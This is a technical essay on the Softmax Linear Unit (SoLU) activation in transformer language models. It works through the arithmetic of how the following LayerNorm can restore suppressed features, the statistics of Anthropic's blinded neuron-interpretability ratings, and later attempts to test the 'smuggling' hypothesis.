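*Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, explains that the core nonlinear operation in layer normalization (LN) is almost the same as scaling a vector to a fixed length. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale and shift are linear operations, so a network could fold them into W₂ and b₂, but it could not fold in the division by the standard deviation. For a layer of n neurons, this division always gives the vector a length of √n, which is about 45.3 for 2,048 neurons. If one entry takes up more of that length, the others have to take up less. A commenter on the post compares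 this effect to lateral inhibition.

The same commenter guesses that a nonlinearity placed before LN would keep strongly negative neurons from disturbing the positive ones. The function x · exp(x) works this way. It never falls below about −0.37, however negative the input, but reaches 218 at an input of 4, so only neurons with large positive inputs can dominate the LN.

The softmax denominator still affects the pre-LN activations a researcher sees. A neuron with an input of 4 always has the same value of x · exp(x), but its SoLU value also depends on the rest of the layer. The denominator therefore changes which texts appear to activate a neuron most strongly, even though it doesn't change the model's predictions.

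### How a suppressed pattern regains its strength

A layer of 2,048 neurons shows the effect at a realistic width. The checkpoint name in Hugging Face's *SoLU_3L512W_C4_Code / model_final.pth* suggests a three-layer SoLU model by Nanda with a residual stream 512 wide. MLP layers are usually four times as wide as the residual stream, so each would have 2,048 neurons.

Suppose a feature is spread over the entire layer, so that it gives half of the neurons an input of +1 and the other half −1. The softmax denominator is

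1,024 · exp(1) + 1,024 · exp(−1) ≈ 3,160

SoLU therefore maps each neuron at +1 to exp(1)/3,160, or about 0.0009, and each neuron at −1 to about −0.0001. Someone inspecting the pre-LN activations would see almost no activity in the layer.

The mean of these outputs is about 0.00037, and their standard deviation is exactly 1/2,048, or about 0.00049. LN subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which returns the values to +1 and −1. This restores the original pattern to full strength, so W₂ can use it as if SoLU had never suppressed it.

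Now suppose that a neuron-aligned feature, one carried mainly by a single neuron, raises the input of one of the neurons at −1 to 10. The denominator rises to about 25,186. SoLU outputs about 8.75 for the strong neuron and about 0.0001 or −0.00001 for the others. The standard deviation of these outputs is about 0.19, nearly all of it due to the strong neuron. After LN, the strong neuron has a value of about 45.2, and the others have about −0.0218 or −0.0224. The difference between the two halves of the pattern falls from 2 to about 0.0006, a factor of more than 3,000.

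The change does not happen suddenly. The table shows the result for different inputs to the strong neuron, with the rest of the pattern unchanged:

| Input to the strong neuron | Its value after SoLU | Its value after LN | Difference between the +1 and −1 neurons after LN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 8.7 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 43.1 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 45.2 | 0.058 |
| 8 | 3.88 | 45.2 | 0.0059 |
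| 10 | 8.75 | 45.2 | 0.0006 |

With an input of 4, the neuron's activation after SoLU is only 0.07, compared with 8.75 in the last row. After LN, however, it is close to the maximum for a single neuron in this layer. Pre-LN activations can therefore greatly understate how strongly a neuron affects the rest of the network.

The LN also lowers the input that a neuron needs to dominate the output. At this width, a neuron needs an input of about 7.6 to get half of the softmax, but after LN its share of the variance matters instead. Against the ±1 pattern, an input of about 3.1 gives the neuron half of the variance, even though it has less than 1% of the softmax.

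The exponential causes most of this suppression. If we put the same inputs through GELU and then LN, a neuron at 10 reduces the difference between the two halves of the pattern only from 2 to about 1.84. In a SoLU model, the spread feature reaches later layers at full strength on some tokens and nearly disappears on others. The LN lets spread features through on tokens where no neuron is strongly active, but the pressure to give important features their own neurons remains.

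This arithmetic shows that the route exists, but we need other evidence to tell whether trained models use it. The example also fits the original reason for adding the LN. Without LN, the output of a neuron with input +1 changes by only about 0.0017 per unit change in input. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this rate to about 3.5, compared with about 1.07 for GELU at the same input. The LN thus gives the network a much stronger training signal whenever SoLU's outputs are small. We can't tell from an improvement in loss alone whether it comes from this benefit or from smuggling, because the same division produces both.

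### Limits to the restoration

LN does not restore every vector that SoLU shrinks. In a layer of four neurons, SoLU turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). LN then subtracts the mean, 0.25, leaving (0, 0, 0, 0). Any learned shift that LN adds afterward is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the feature.

A spread feature survives centring if it affects some neurons differently from others. In a layer of eight neurons, SoLU turns the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) into four values of about 0.18 and four zeros, which LN then turns into four values of 1 and four of −1. Centring deletes only one of the layer's n dimensions, the direction in which all neurons change equally, and a network can easily avoid it. Some versions of LN leave out the centring, and Shleifer and colleagues found that one such version worked equally well in their models. That version would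 restore (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) to (1, 1, 1, 1).

The constant ε, which LN adds to the variance, is a more serious limit at its typical value of 0.00001. In the ±1 pattern, the variance after SoLU is (1/2,048)², or about 0.00000024, 42 times smaller than ε, so LN divides by about 0.0032 instead of 0.00049 and restores the pattern only to about ±0.15.

With ε included, the softmax denominator Z no longer cancels exactly. Multiplying a vector by α before LN is equivalent to replacing ε with ε/α². SoLU multiplies x · exp(x) by 1/Z, so its effective ε is εZ². For the ±1 pattern this is about 100, while the variance of x · exp(x) is only about 2.4. A model that used x · exp(x) as its activation, with the same ε, would restore the pattern almost perfectly. The two activations are therefore equivalent except on tokens where the whole SoLU output is tiny.

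A network can partly overcome this by using larger inputs. If half the inputs are +a and half are −a, the standard deviation after SoLU is exactly a/n. With 2,048 neurons, the variance equals ε when a is about 6.5, and LN then returns values of about ±0.71. A smaller ε would also help.

Dividing the layer into blocks, as Elhage and colleagues did in their larger models, also makes restoration easier. Each block has its own softmax and LN, so the softmax denominator still cancels within each block, apart from the effect of ε. With eight blocks of 256 neurons, the ±1 pattern has a standard deviation of 1/256 after SoLU, and LN restores it to about ±0.78 even with the typical ε. A neuron with an input of 10 suppresses the pattern only in its own block. The other seven blocks still pass it on at ±0.78, whereas a single LN over the whole layer would have let almost nothing through.

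## How the gain in readable neurons was measured

A SoLU model that predicts text as well as an ordinary one is only worth having if its neurons are easier to understand. Elhage and colleagues call a neuron interpretable if its activations reliably correspond to a coherent property of the input that a person can put into words. Establishing this can take a lot of work, as the two papers on a handful of curve detectors show. The researchers wanted to compare hundreds of neurons from several models, so they settled for checking whether a person could find a plausible interpretation of each neuron after a brief look.

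### The rating procedure

For each neuron, an evaluator looked at its top dataset examples, typically the 20 text snippets on which it fired most strongly. Each snippet was a few paragraphs long, with the neuron's activations highlighted in red, shaded by strength. The evaluator spent 1–2 minutes looking for a common theme and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase relating to music.

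An evaluator judging this quickly may accept a theory that closer study would refute, or miss a simple rule that fits. Elhage and colleagues still expected the ratings to correlate with the results of longer investigation. They also thought quick readability was valuable in itself, because anyone who hopes to reverse-engineer large groups of neurons can't spend long on each.

### The blinded comparison

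The researchers compared baseline and SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, rating 60 random neurons from each model. To separate the effects of SoLU and the post-activation LN, they also trained a 16-layer model that had the LN but not SoLU and rated 60 of its neurons, bringing the total to 660.

The evaluators were three of the paper's authors, evidently Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, whom the paper credits with the quantitative analysis. They had an interest in the outcome, so they rated the neurons in random order without knowing which model each came from. The blinding may have been incomplete, because SoLU changes how the activations look on the screen. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, quotes the team saying in a companion video that the SoLU neurons are "night and day different to look at". An experienced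 evaluator might therefore have guessed which model some neurons came from by the pattern of highlights, and asking the evaluators to guess would have tested this.

The share of neurons that they marked interpretable was:

| Model size | Baseline | SoLU with LN | LN without SoLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% | about halfway between (16 layers only) |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% | not tested |

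In models with up to 40 layers (about 12 billion parameters), SoLU made roughly 1.7 times as many neurons readable at a glance as the baseline did. At 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), the baseline's share of readable neurons hardly changed, but SoLU's was much lower.

### How precise the numbers are

Sixty neurons is a small sample from a large model, and another random draw would have given somewhat different percentages. If evaluators pass a fraction p of n randomly chosen neurons, and we treat the ratings as independent, the standard error of that fraction is

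√(p(1 − p) / n)

For 35% of 60 neurons this is about 6.2 percentage points, and for 60% of 60 it is about 6.3. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(6.2² + 6.3²), or about 8.8 points. A range of roughly two standard errors on either side of the measured gap gives an approximate 95% interval:

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
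| SoLU and baseline, one size up to 40 layers | 25 | 8.8 | 8 to 42 |
| SoLU and baseline, four sizes up to 40 layers pooled | 25 | 4.4 | 16 to 34 |
| SoLU and baseline, 64 layers | 9 | 8.8 | −8 to 26 |
| LN only and baseline, 16 layers | about 12.5 | 8.9 | −5 to 30 |
| SoLU and LN only, 16 layers | about 12.5 | 9.0 | −5 to 30 |

The last two rows assume that the 16-layer models matched the general rates of 35% and 60%, and that the LN-only model fell exactly halfway between them.

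Each model size on its own gives only a rough estimate of the gain. Pooled over the four smaller sizes, the gap is more than five times its standard error, so sampling chance is not a credible explanation. Elhage and colleagues make the same point less formally, citing the sample size and the consistency of the gap and the rates.

These standard errors cover only the choice of neurons, not differences between training runs, which could matter because each row of neurons came from one trained model. The four smaller sizes reduce this concern, since each involved a separately trained pair and the gap appeared every time. The samples are also too small to show where in a network the gain occurs, because sixty neurons from a 64-layer model is less than one per layer.

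The evaluators' ratings also differed. One rated about 20% of baseline neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, while the other two gave about 40% and 60%. If the three divided the neurons equally, their combined baseline rate would be 33%, close to the published figure, and each would have rated about 100 baseline neurons. A 20-point difference between samples of that size would be nearly four standard errors, so the evaluators probably applied different standards.

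After unblinding the data and discussing it, Elhage and colleagues thought this evaluator had applied a higher standard and been less willing to ignore small activations. They suggest that SoLU's benefit may be larger under a stricter definition of "interpretable", but hesitate to conclude much from this.

An explanation less favorable to SoLU also fits this pattern. SoLU shrinks weak activations relative to strong ones before evaluators see them. An evaluator who objects to weak firings that don't fit a neuron's theme will therefore find fewer of them highlighted in a SoLU model, even if the inputs to its neurons are just as mixed.

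### The model with layer normalization alone

If the model with only the added layer normalization (LN) really falls halfway between the other two, then LN accounts for about half of the gain, and SoLU itself contributes about 12 points instead of 25. Elhage and colleagues conclude that LN alone may provide some but not all of the benefit, which is plausible because LN also makes neurons compete.

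However, the sample is too small to tell whether the LN contributes none of the gain in readability or all of it. A rate of 47.5% among 60 neurons has an approximate 95% interval of 35% to 60%, which runs from the baseline rate to the SoLU rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 12.5 points, the researchers would have needed about 240 neurons from each model, four times as many as they rated.

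A complete design would also include a model with SoLU and no LN. Elhage and colleagues had only early impressions of such models and did not put any through the blinded test. The test therefore cannot show whether SoLU alone produces the same gain, or a larger one that adding LN reduces.

### The weak result at 64 layers

In a sample of 60, rates of 33% and 42% correspond to 20 and 25 neurons, so SoLU's advantage at 64 layers is five neurons. If there were no real difference between the models, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. Elhage and colleagues write that SoLU still provides a nonzero gain at this size, but their measurement is only compatible with that claim and does not establish it.

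The 64-layer result does not establish a collapse either. The paper describes a "sharp transition" at around 50 billion parameters, but the interval for the 64-layer gap just reaches the 25 points seen in smaller models. The gap is 16 points smaller than in the pooled results, with a standard error of about 10 on that difference. The fall in the SoLU rate, from 60% to 42%, is better supported, at about 2.5 standard errors. However, the 64-layer model was chosen for this comparison after the fact because its result was the most disappointing of five sizes, which makes an unusual result easier to find. Detecting a 9-point gap reliably would take around 500 neurons per model.

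Elhage and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline, if it is real. Larger models may have neurons for more sophisticated concepts. These neurons would still be interpretable, but an evaluator would be less likely to recognise the concepts in 1–2 minutes. The researchers had the impression that the 64-layer model did represent such concepts, though they describe this as anecdotal. Alternatively, something about very deep models or how they train may weaken the effect of SoLU.

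The share of readable neurons in the ordinary 64-layer model stayed at about a third, which is some evidence against the first explanation. If concepts become harder to recognise as models grow, we might expect that share to fall too. The explanation could still hold if the readable neurons in a baseline model represent mostly simple things at any size, and SoLU's extra readable neurons are the ones that become sophisticated. Giving evaluators half an hour per neuron would help to separate the explanations, because the SoLU rate should recover if the concepts are merely difficult.

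Whatever the cause, the result weakened at the model size closest to that of the frontier models of 2022. Elhage and colleagues took this as a reason to test interpretability methods on the largest models available, and they were unsure whether SoLU would help at still larger sizes.

### What top examples leave out

Testing more neurons would shrink the standard errors, but the test would still measure the wrong thing, because the evaluators saw almost no negative examples. A negative example is text that fits the proposed rule but does not activate the neuron. Evaluators could notice such text only if it appeared in the same snippet as a strong firing. For example, a neuron might fire only on descriptions of orchestral music. If all 20 snippets were about orchestras, an evaluator could reasonably write "music" and never find out that the neuron does not fire on jazz.

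The other gap is in weak activations. As in the toy networks, a neuron may have secondary features too weak to appear among its top 20 snippets. Elhage and colleagues knew of Bolukbasi and colleagues' warning that top examples, especially from a narrow dataset, can misleadingly suggest that transformer neurons are interpretable.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a later Anthropic paper, gives a well-measured example of both problems. It used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer, including one that responds to Arabic script. Looking only at this feature's strongest activations would reveal neither problem. When its activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are in Arabic script, but when it is barely active, only 25% are. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text, so even 25% is a strong association, but most of the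 weakest activations are on something else. The feature also fails to fire on some Arabic text, such as several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fires instead.

Concentrating on strong activations is still defensible. Bricken and colleagues point out that larger activations affect a model's predictions more, so interpreting them correctly matters most. In their one-layer model, the effect is close to proportional to the activation. This defence is weaker for SoLU models, because an activation that looks negligible to an evaluator before layer normalization can be large after it.

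The softmax denominator also affects which examples rank highest. In a SoLU model, a token that excites several neurons will rank lower than a token that excites only one. The top examples of a SoLU neuron therefore favour text that excites few other neurons, and such text may be easier to summarise. Some of the gain could come from this selection rather than from a change in what the neuron responds to. Ranking the examples for both models by the neurons' raw inputs would remove this difference in selection.

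Evaluators' mistakes can create a false gain only if their error rates differ between the two models. Suppose evaluators correctly pass 80% of truly interpretable neurons and wrongly pass 20% of the others in both models. The observed rates of 35% and 60% would then correspond to true rates of 25% and 67%, so the real gain would be larger than the measured one. But suppose only 25% of neurons are interpretable in both models, and evaluators wrongly pass 53% of the others in the SoLU model, rather than 20%, because unrelated features activate those neurons only weakly. The observed rates would again be 35% and 60%, with no real gain. The blinded test cannot distinguish these two cases.

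### Why the researchers lost confidence in the metric

After publication, Elhage and colleagues added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their metric. They had hoped that a neuron with a single meaning at strong activations would usually have a single meaning in general. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least once researchers optimise for clean strong activations. They had used the metric to guide architectural experiments aimed at monosemantic models, and they now think it is probably a poor guide for that purpose.

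Suppose that two unrelated features, music and legal citations, each give a neuron an input of about 8. The neuron's top examples contain both, so it fails the test. If a change to the architecture leads training to lower the input from legal citations to 4, the top examples are all about music and the neuron passes, although it still responds to both features. In an ordinary model, nothing in particular pushes unrelated features to the weak end of a neuron's range, so the strong activations may be fairly representative of the rest. A design that pushes them there improves the score without making the neuron monosemantic.

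SoLU with the added LN is well suited to producing this result. In the earlier example of a layer with 2,048 neurons, music would appear more than 50 times as strong as legal citations on the evaluator's screen. After the LN, the two values would be almost equal, or differ by a factor of less than 2.5 with the typical ε, so later layers would receive a substantial signal from both. This arithmetic applies only to a constructed layer. The section on small activations covers trained layers.

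The researchers chose the SoLU design because it favours large activations in a few neurons, and they judged it by looking at large activations. This leaves room for the same problem, even though nobody trained the models directly on the evaluators' ratings. A commenter on the LessWrong summary extends the worry to the whole field. If researchers keep the methods whose results look interpretable, and their checks are too weak to detect what remains hidden, they may select for models that only look easy to understand.

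The strong activations are still informative. According to the note, a clean set of top examples may show that a neuron represents one feature more strongly than others, and that feature may be worth studying. But it would be a mistake to count such a neuron as monosemantic.

### Rating the full range of activations

Bricken and colleagues designed their human evaluation to avoid this weakness, which they attribute to earlier work, including their own group's. They divided each neuron's or learned feature's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled uniformly from these. An evaluator then formed one hypothesis about the whole range and scored how well each sampled interval fitted it. A neuron that responds to music at its highest activations and to legal citations at lower ones would score well in some intervals and badly in others.

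The scores ran from 0 to 14 and were the sum of several ratings:

- confidence in the interpretation, up to 3 points
- consistency of the activating tokens with it, up to 5 points
- consistency of the neuron's or feature's effect on the model's next-token predictions, up to 3 points
- specificity of the interpretation, up to 3 points

If some of the effects on predictions did not fit the interpretation, the evaluator could add a point when their sizes were clearly separate from those of the effects that did fit. This rubric also covers whether the neuron's influence on the output makes sense, an important addition because the SoLU test covered only what activates a neuron.

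Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons blind. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median interval of a learned feature scored 12. Even for learned features, stronger activations fitted the hypotheses better than weaker ones.

A median of 0 for neurons is compatible with the 35% that the SoLU evaluators found readable in their baselines, because if about 65% of neurons are unreadable, the median neuron is unreadable too. The models also differed. Bricken and colleagues studied a single small transformer with 512 MLP neurons and the ReLU activation function.

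Careful scoring is slow, so they also automated part of it. They had Anthropic's language model Claude write an explanation of each feature or neuron, then use the explanation to predict activations on new text. Each test used 60 short examples, half of them from across the activation range. Claude predicted the activations of the learned features significantly better than those of the neurons, which agreed with Jermyn's scores. An automated test like this could cover thousands of neurons and would largely solve the sample-size problem of the SoLU comparison.

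Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with learned features and did not rate SoLU neurons, so we can't infer from their results how SoLU would do on a full-range test. An evaluator running such a test would need to choose the scale carefully. If a SoLU neuron in the constructed layer has a maximum input of 10, its pre-LN activation reaches 8.75, and 11 equal intervals are each about 0.8 wide. Every positive input up to 6 then falls into the lowest interval, since an input of 6 gives only 0.68. An evaluator who sampled evenly from the pre-LN intervals would still see very little of the range where other features might be. Intervals based on post-LN activations, or on the neuron's raw input, would reveal more of that range.

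### The lack of an independent repetition

Nobody appears to have published an independent repetition of the blinded comparison between SoLU and GELU neurons. The LessWrong summary, posted soon after the paper appeared, included a request for one with a larger sample. Later papers mostly rely on the original result without measuring it again. *Neuron to Graph* cites the higher share of single-feature neurons as a reason for testing its method on a SoLU model, and Barez and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for the same claim in their 2026 survey.

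Brown and colleagues independently compared SoLU and GELU models in stitching experiments, which measured how well one model could use another's representations. A model's performance on that test does not show whether a person can read its neurons.

The nearest outside evidence comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations of neurons and scored each one by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. OpenAI reports that training models with different activation functions improved these scores, and the paper's credits mention a sparse activation function among the experiments. This supports the idea that the activation function affects how easily neurons can be explained, but it does not test SoLU. The scoring also has a similar limitation. Bricken and colleagues point out that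 it used a mixture of top examples and random text, and that a sparse feature is inactive on most random text. The score therefore depends mainly on telling strong activations from zero.

Repeating the measurement at small scale would require little new training. The GELU and SoLU models that Brown and colleagues stitched together are already matched pairs, and *Neuron to Graph* uses a public resource that lists the top 20 examples for every neuron in its SoLU model. Raters from outside Anthropic could check the original 25-point gap by rating a few hundred neurons per model. They could then rate the same neurons across their full range of post-LN activations to see how much of the gap remains when weak activations are included.

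## Evidence that features hide in small activations

The arithmetic of the post-activation layer normalization (LN) shows that a SoLU layer can pass spread-out features to the rest of the network, but not that trained models do this. Elhage and colleagues suspect that they do, and that the result is something like two tiers of features. In their description, neuron-aligned features dominate the activations whenever any are present. Features spread over many neurons have a large effect only on the remaining tokens, where the LN enlarges what SoLU shrank. They also suspect that there are many of these spread-out features and that the model's loss depends on them.

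If this smuggling hypothesis is right, researchers should find the following in a trained model:

- The LN enlarges activations far more on tokens where no neuron dominates.
- Among a neuron's weak activations, text unrelated to its theme is more common after the LN than before it.
- On some tokens the MLP layer changes the prediction a great deal although no single neuron does.
- Removing a spread pattern from the post-LN activations raises the loss, mainly on tokens where no neuron dominates.
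- A trained model gets worse if the LN has to divide by the same number on every token.

Elhage and colleagues tested only the prediction about weak activations.

### The left/right neuron

"Softmax Linear Units" examines text on which a neuron fired at many different strengths, not just the strongest, using both pre-LN and post-LN activations. It reports a strong impression, from a variety of neurons that had seemed interpretable, that many more post-LN than pre-LN examples failed to fit the neuron's apparent meaning. The misfits were most common where the neuron was only slightly active.

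As a somewhat more objective check, one of the researchers took a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially as adjectives for parts of the body. He sorted around a thousand pre-LN and post-LN examples by whether they fitted that description. At low activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LN than before it. Elhage and colleagues write that this is exactly the pattern they would expect from smuggling.

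"Softmax Linear Units" also warns that the exercise was informal and unblinded, though it says the effect seemed too large to be a product of bias. Sampling error is a minor concern. If the exercise used 500 examples of each kind, spread over ten levels of activation, each level would have about 50, and the standard error of a percentage would be at most about 7 percentage points. The judgments are a bigger worry, because somebody has to decide whether "left the room" or "right now" fits a neuron for left and right body parts, and a person who knows which examples come from after layer normalization may decide such cases differently. The exercise also covered only one neuron, which was not picked at random.

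### What else could produce the pattern

Layer normalization changes which tokens rank highly for a given neuron, because it scales up tokens with small activations more than tokens with large ones. Leaving aside its learned scale and shift, it doesn't change which neuron is strongest on a given token. Tokens with small activations therefore move up every neuron's ranking, and most of them are unrelated to any particular neuron's theme. This fits the smuggling hypothesis well, since under that hypothesis features spread across many neurons act on these same tokens.

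But the same thing would happen if the small activations were noise. Suppose that on some unrelated token, the inputs to a layer of 2,048 neurons are random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the left/right neuron gets an input of 2. SoLU turns this into about 0.0044. If the neuron gets an input of 10 on the word "left", its activation there is about 8.7, so its activation on the unrelated token is only 0.05% of that. Sampling examples at, say, 5% of the neuron's maximum would miss the unrelated token.

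After the LN, the unrelated token has a value of about 2.2 and the word "left" about 45. The unrelated token has risen from 0.05% to 5% of the maximum, or to about 2.4% with the typical ε. A standard normal variable exceeds 2 on about 2% of draws, so such tokens would be common, probably more common than the words "left" and "right". The weak end of the post-LN range would fill with unrelated text, even though the layer in this example represents nothing on those tokens.

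Small activations in real models plausibly carry information, though the left/right experiment did not measure whether they do. Layer normalization gives its output nearly the same length on every token, so an MLP block adds a substantial vector to the residual stream even when all its neurons have small activations. Random vectors of that size would hurt predictions, so training should either cancel them or make them useful.

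Ordinary polysemanticity could also explain the result. A neuron may have a secondary feature that it shares with only one or two other neurons. Layer normalization would enlarge that feature too, and the examples for a single neuron would look the same as if the feature were spread over hundreds of neurons. A researcher could tell these cases apart by checking how many neurons have the same unrelated texts among their weak activations.

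The experiment also didn't compare the results with those of an ordinary model. Weak activations often fit a neuron's or feature's meaning poorly in any network, as Bricken and colleagues found with their Arabic feature, so the informative part of the left/right result is the difference between the pre-LN and post-LN examples. We don't know how large that difference would be in a GELU model with the same LN added.

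### Three tests for a one-layer model

In early 2023 Neel Nanda included the smuggling hypothesis in a list of open problems for newcomers to the field. He suggested looking for evidence in his own one-layer SoLU model, where the analysis is simpler than in a deep one. With no later layers to process a neuron's output, it can affect the prediction only by adding directly to the model's logits, the scores that a final softmax turns into next-token probabilities. The contribution of neuron i to the logit of token t is

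aᵢ · (wᵢ · uₜ) / σ

where aᵢ is the neuron's post-LN activation, wᵢ is its column of W₂ and uₜ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of t. The number σ is the standard deviation by which the model's final LN divides the residual stream. Computing these contributions is called direct logit attribution.

Nanda's simplest suggestion was to check how much the LN's scale factor varies between tokens. This factor is one divided by the standard deviation of the LN's input. In the constructed layer with the ±1 pattern, it is 2,048 when no neuron is strong (about 310 with the typical ε) and about 5 when one neuron has an input of 10. If the factor hardly varied in a real model, the LN could not be restoring suppressed features on only some tokens, which would count against the hypothesis. Large variation would be weaker evidence in its favor, because the size of SoLU's output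 varies enormously regardless of what the network represents. With GELU instead of SoLU, the same change in input changes the factor by less than 10%.

He also suggested looking for neurons with a low activation before the LN but a large direct effect on the logits. Finding some would show that pre-LN activations can be misleading, but not that features are spread out, because a neuron-aligned feature can behave the same way. The neuron with an input of 4 in the constructed layer is an example.

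The remaining suggestion, the closest to the hypothesis, is to look for tokens where the whole MLP layer has a large effect on the logits but no single neuron does. If each of 2,048 neurons adds 0.002 to the logit of the correct token, nobody inspecting them one by one would notice the effect. Together they add about 4.1, which multiplies the odds of that token by about 60. This test needs a GELU model for comparison too, since ordinary layers may also work through many small contributions. Fifty readable neurons that each contribute a little could also produce this pattern, even if no features were hidden in small activations.

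### The hackathon study

Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues tried all three suggestions at an AI safety hackathon run by Apart Research, and described the work in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (2023). "Smearing" is their word for spreading a feature over many neurons. They used Nanda's one-layer model and had ChatGPT write most of their prompts.

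The researchers found that the scale factor grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens in the prompt, both for ordinary sentences and for the word "ice" repeated over and over. For strings of random words, it peaked at about 15 tokens and fell steadily beyond 25. The researchers could not explain the difference. The factor clearly varies, but prompt length isn't the variable that matters for smuggling features through in small activations. A plot of the scale factor against the strength of the most active neuron would have been more useful, especially alongside the layer's effect on the logits.

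Bagiński and colleagues looked for neurons with small activations but strong effects. They took the lowest 10% of activations at each position, removed the corresponding values after the layer normalization and recorded how much the loss changed. Any such neurons should have formed a separate cluster on a plot of activation against change in loss. The team found no such cluster, either among the lowest 10% or when they repeated the experiment with all activations.

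They then looked for positions that mattered to the prediction but had no outstanding neuron. They scored each position by multiplying two numbers:

- the increase in loss when they removed that position's activations
- 1 / (maximum activation − mean activation), which is large when no neuron stands out

If smuggling occurs, the LN should enlarge the high-scoring positions more than random ones. A comparison of the mean activation before and after the LN showed no difference. A final test plotted the MLP layer's direct effect on the logits for different tokens, to look for tokens where the layer had a large effect but no single neuron did. This gave no clear result either.

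The researchers concluded that they had "failed to find compelling evidence" for the hypothesis and that the question remained unresolved. They listed as an open question whether their experiments contained evidence of smuggling that they had not recognised. They also warned that they had written the paper quickly, that the code might have bugs and that nobody had carefully checked the results.

### How much the null result counts

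The removal experiment could hardly have detected a feature spread across many neurons. Its plots pair each activation with a change in loss, which suggests that the researchers removed neurons one at a time, although the paper doesn't state this. If a feature adds 4.1 to the correct logit through equal contributions from 2,048 neurons, removing one neuron lowers that logit by 0.002 and raises the loss on that token by at most 0.002 nats. The average increase over a 20-token prompt is at most 0.0001 nats. Removing the entire feature could raise the loss on the same token by up to 4.1 nats.

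Removing the lowest 10% together instead would still have weakened an evenly spread feature by only about 10%. The experiment had a fair chance of finding a few quiet neurons with large individual effects. It is therefore modest evidence that such neurons are uncommon, at least on these prompts, but the smuggling hypothesis could be true without them.

The comparison of means has a different problem, because the LN subtracts the mean. Before the learned scale and shift, the average over the neurons is therefore zero on every token, however much the LN enlarged the vector. If Bagiński and colleagues averaged signed values over the neurons, their ratio carries almost no information about enlargement, which a ratio of standard deviations would have measured.

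A correct measurement at the post-activation LN should almost certainly have found a difference, with or without smuggling. SoLU outputs rarely go far below zero, so a vector whose largest value is barely above its mean has a small standard deviation, and the LN scales it up more. These are the vectors that score highly. The lack of any difference is therefore probably better explained by a measurement error than by how the model works.

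Bagiński and colleagues also leave it unclear which normalization layer they measured. A one-layer SoLU transformer of this type has four: before the attention module, before the MLP block, directly after SoLU and before the logits. Only the one after SoLU is relevant to smuggling. They refer to the "MLP-block LayerNorm", which could mean either the LN before the block or the one inside it. Elsewhere they describe activations "between the MLP and before the subsequent LayerNorm", which could mean either the output of SoLU or the output of the whole block, before the final LN.

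The software makes this easy to confuse. According to a comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/utilities/activation_functions.py*, the SoLU function there computes only x · softmax(x), and a separate part of the code adds the LN. Only the "mid" activations lie between the SoLU function and the LN. The hackathon paper's introduction adds to the doubt by describing LN as scaling neurons in the residual stream and suggesting that the learned scale γ may recover the suppressed features. But γ is the same on every token, so it can't enlarge activations more on tokens where they are small than on tokens where they are large. Dividing by the standard deviation does that, so the scale-factor experiment used the right quantity, provided that it used the right layer.

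The small number of prompts is a bigger problem for claims about particular features than for the general claim. A feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 tokens of text. But if smuggling accounts for much of the performance that layer normalization restored, it should affect a good share of ordinary tokens, so a modest sample should be enough to detect it with a suitable measurement.

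The study hardly changes how likely it is that features hide in small activations. Nobody appears to have published a better test since. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, an online table where researchers can record their work on Nanda's problems, lists no completed work on this one. But it also omits the hackathon study, so other work may be missing too. The table also lists no completed work on a related problem, which is to compare a SoLU neuron's top examples before SoLU, after SoLU and after the LN.

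*Minor interpretability exploration 2* provides some indirect evidence from a toy model. The post reran Anthropic's toy experiments on superposition with 26 other activation functions, including SoLU, and no LN. As the artificial features became rarer, the SoLU network had less superposition overall than the ReLU network, but "a lot more low-level superposition". So competition can leave many weak overlaps even without LN to enlarge them. The author calls the results low-stakes and SoLU's behaviour weird. The original toy setup also has no activation function on its hidden layer, so it only loosely resembles an MLP block.

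### Removing whole patterns

A better test would intervene on many neurons at once, after the LN. If a researcher removed small activations before the LN, the LN would rescale the rest, and the result would be hard to interpret. A simple version of the test would keep the ten strongest post-LN neurons on each token, replace every other neuron's value with its average over a large body of text, and measure the rise in loss.

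If the model uses information in the small activations, removing them should raise the loss most on tokens where no neuron dominates. If they are noise, the loss should hardly rise even on those tokens. In the constructed layer, when one neuron has an input of 10, all the others together account for only about 0.05% of the squared length of the post-LN vector, so removing them would change little.

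This would still not separate spread features from neuron-aligned features that happen to be weak. For that, researchers would have to remove particular directions. Given a direction d of length 1 that involves hundreds of neurons, they could replace the activation vector a with

a′ = a − ((a − ā) · d) d

where ā is the average activation vector. In the constructed layer, this would erase the ±1 pattern completely while changing each neuron by only about 1, compared with the 45 that a dominant neuron can reach. Removing random directions with the same amount of variation would serve as a control. Suppose that removing d makes the model worse at predicting legal citations and little else, and that removing any single neuron has no such effect. That would be a good example of a smuggled feature, and finding many such directions would establish the hypothesis.

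### Training dictionaries on both sides of the LN

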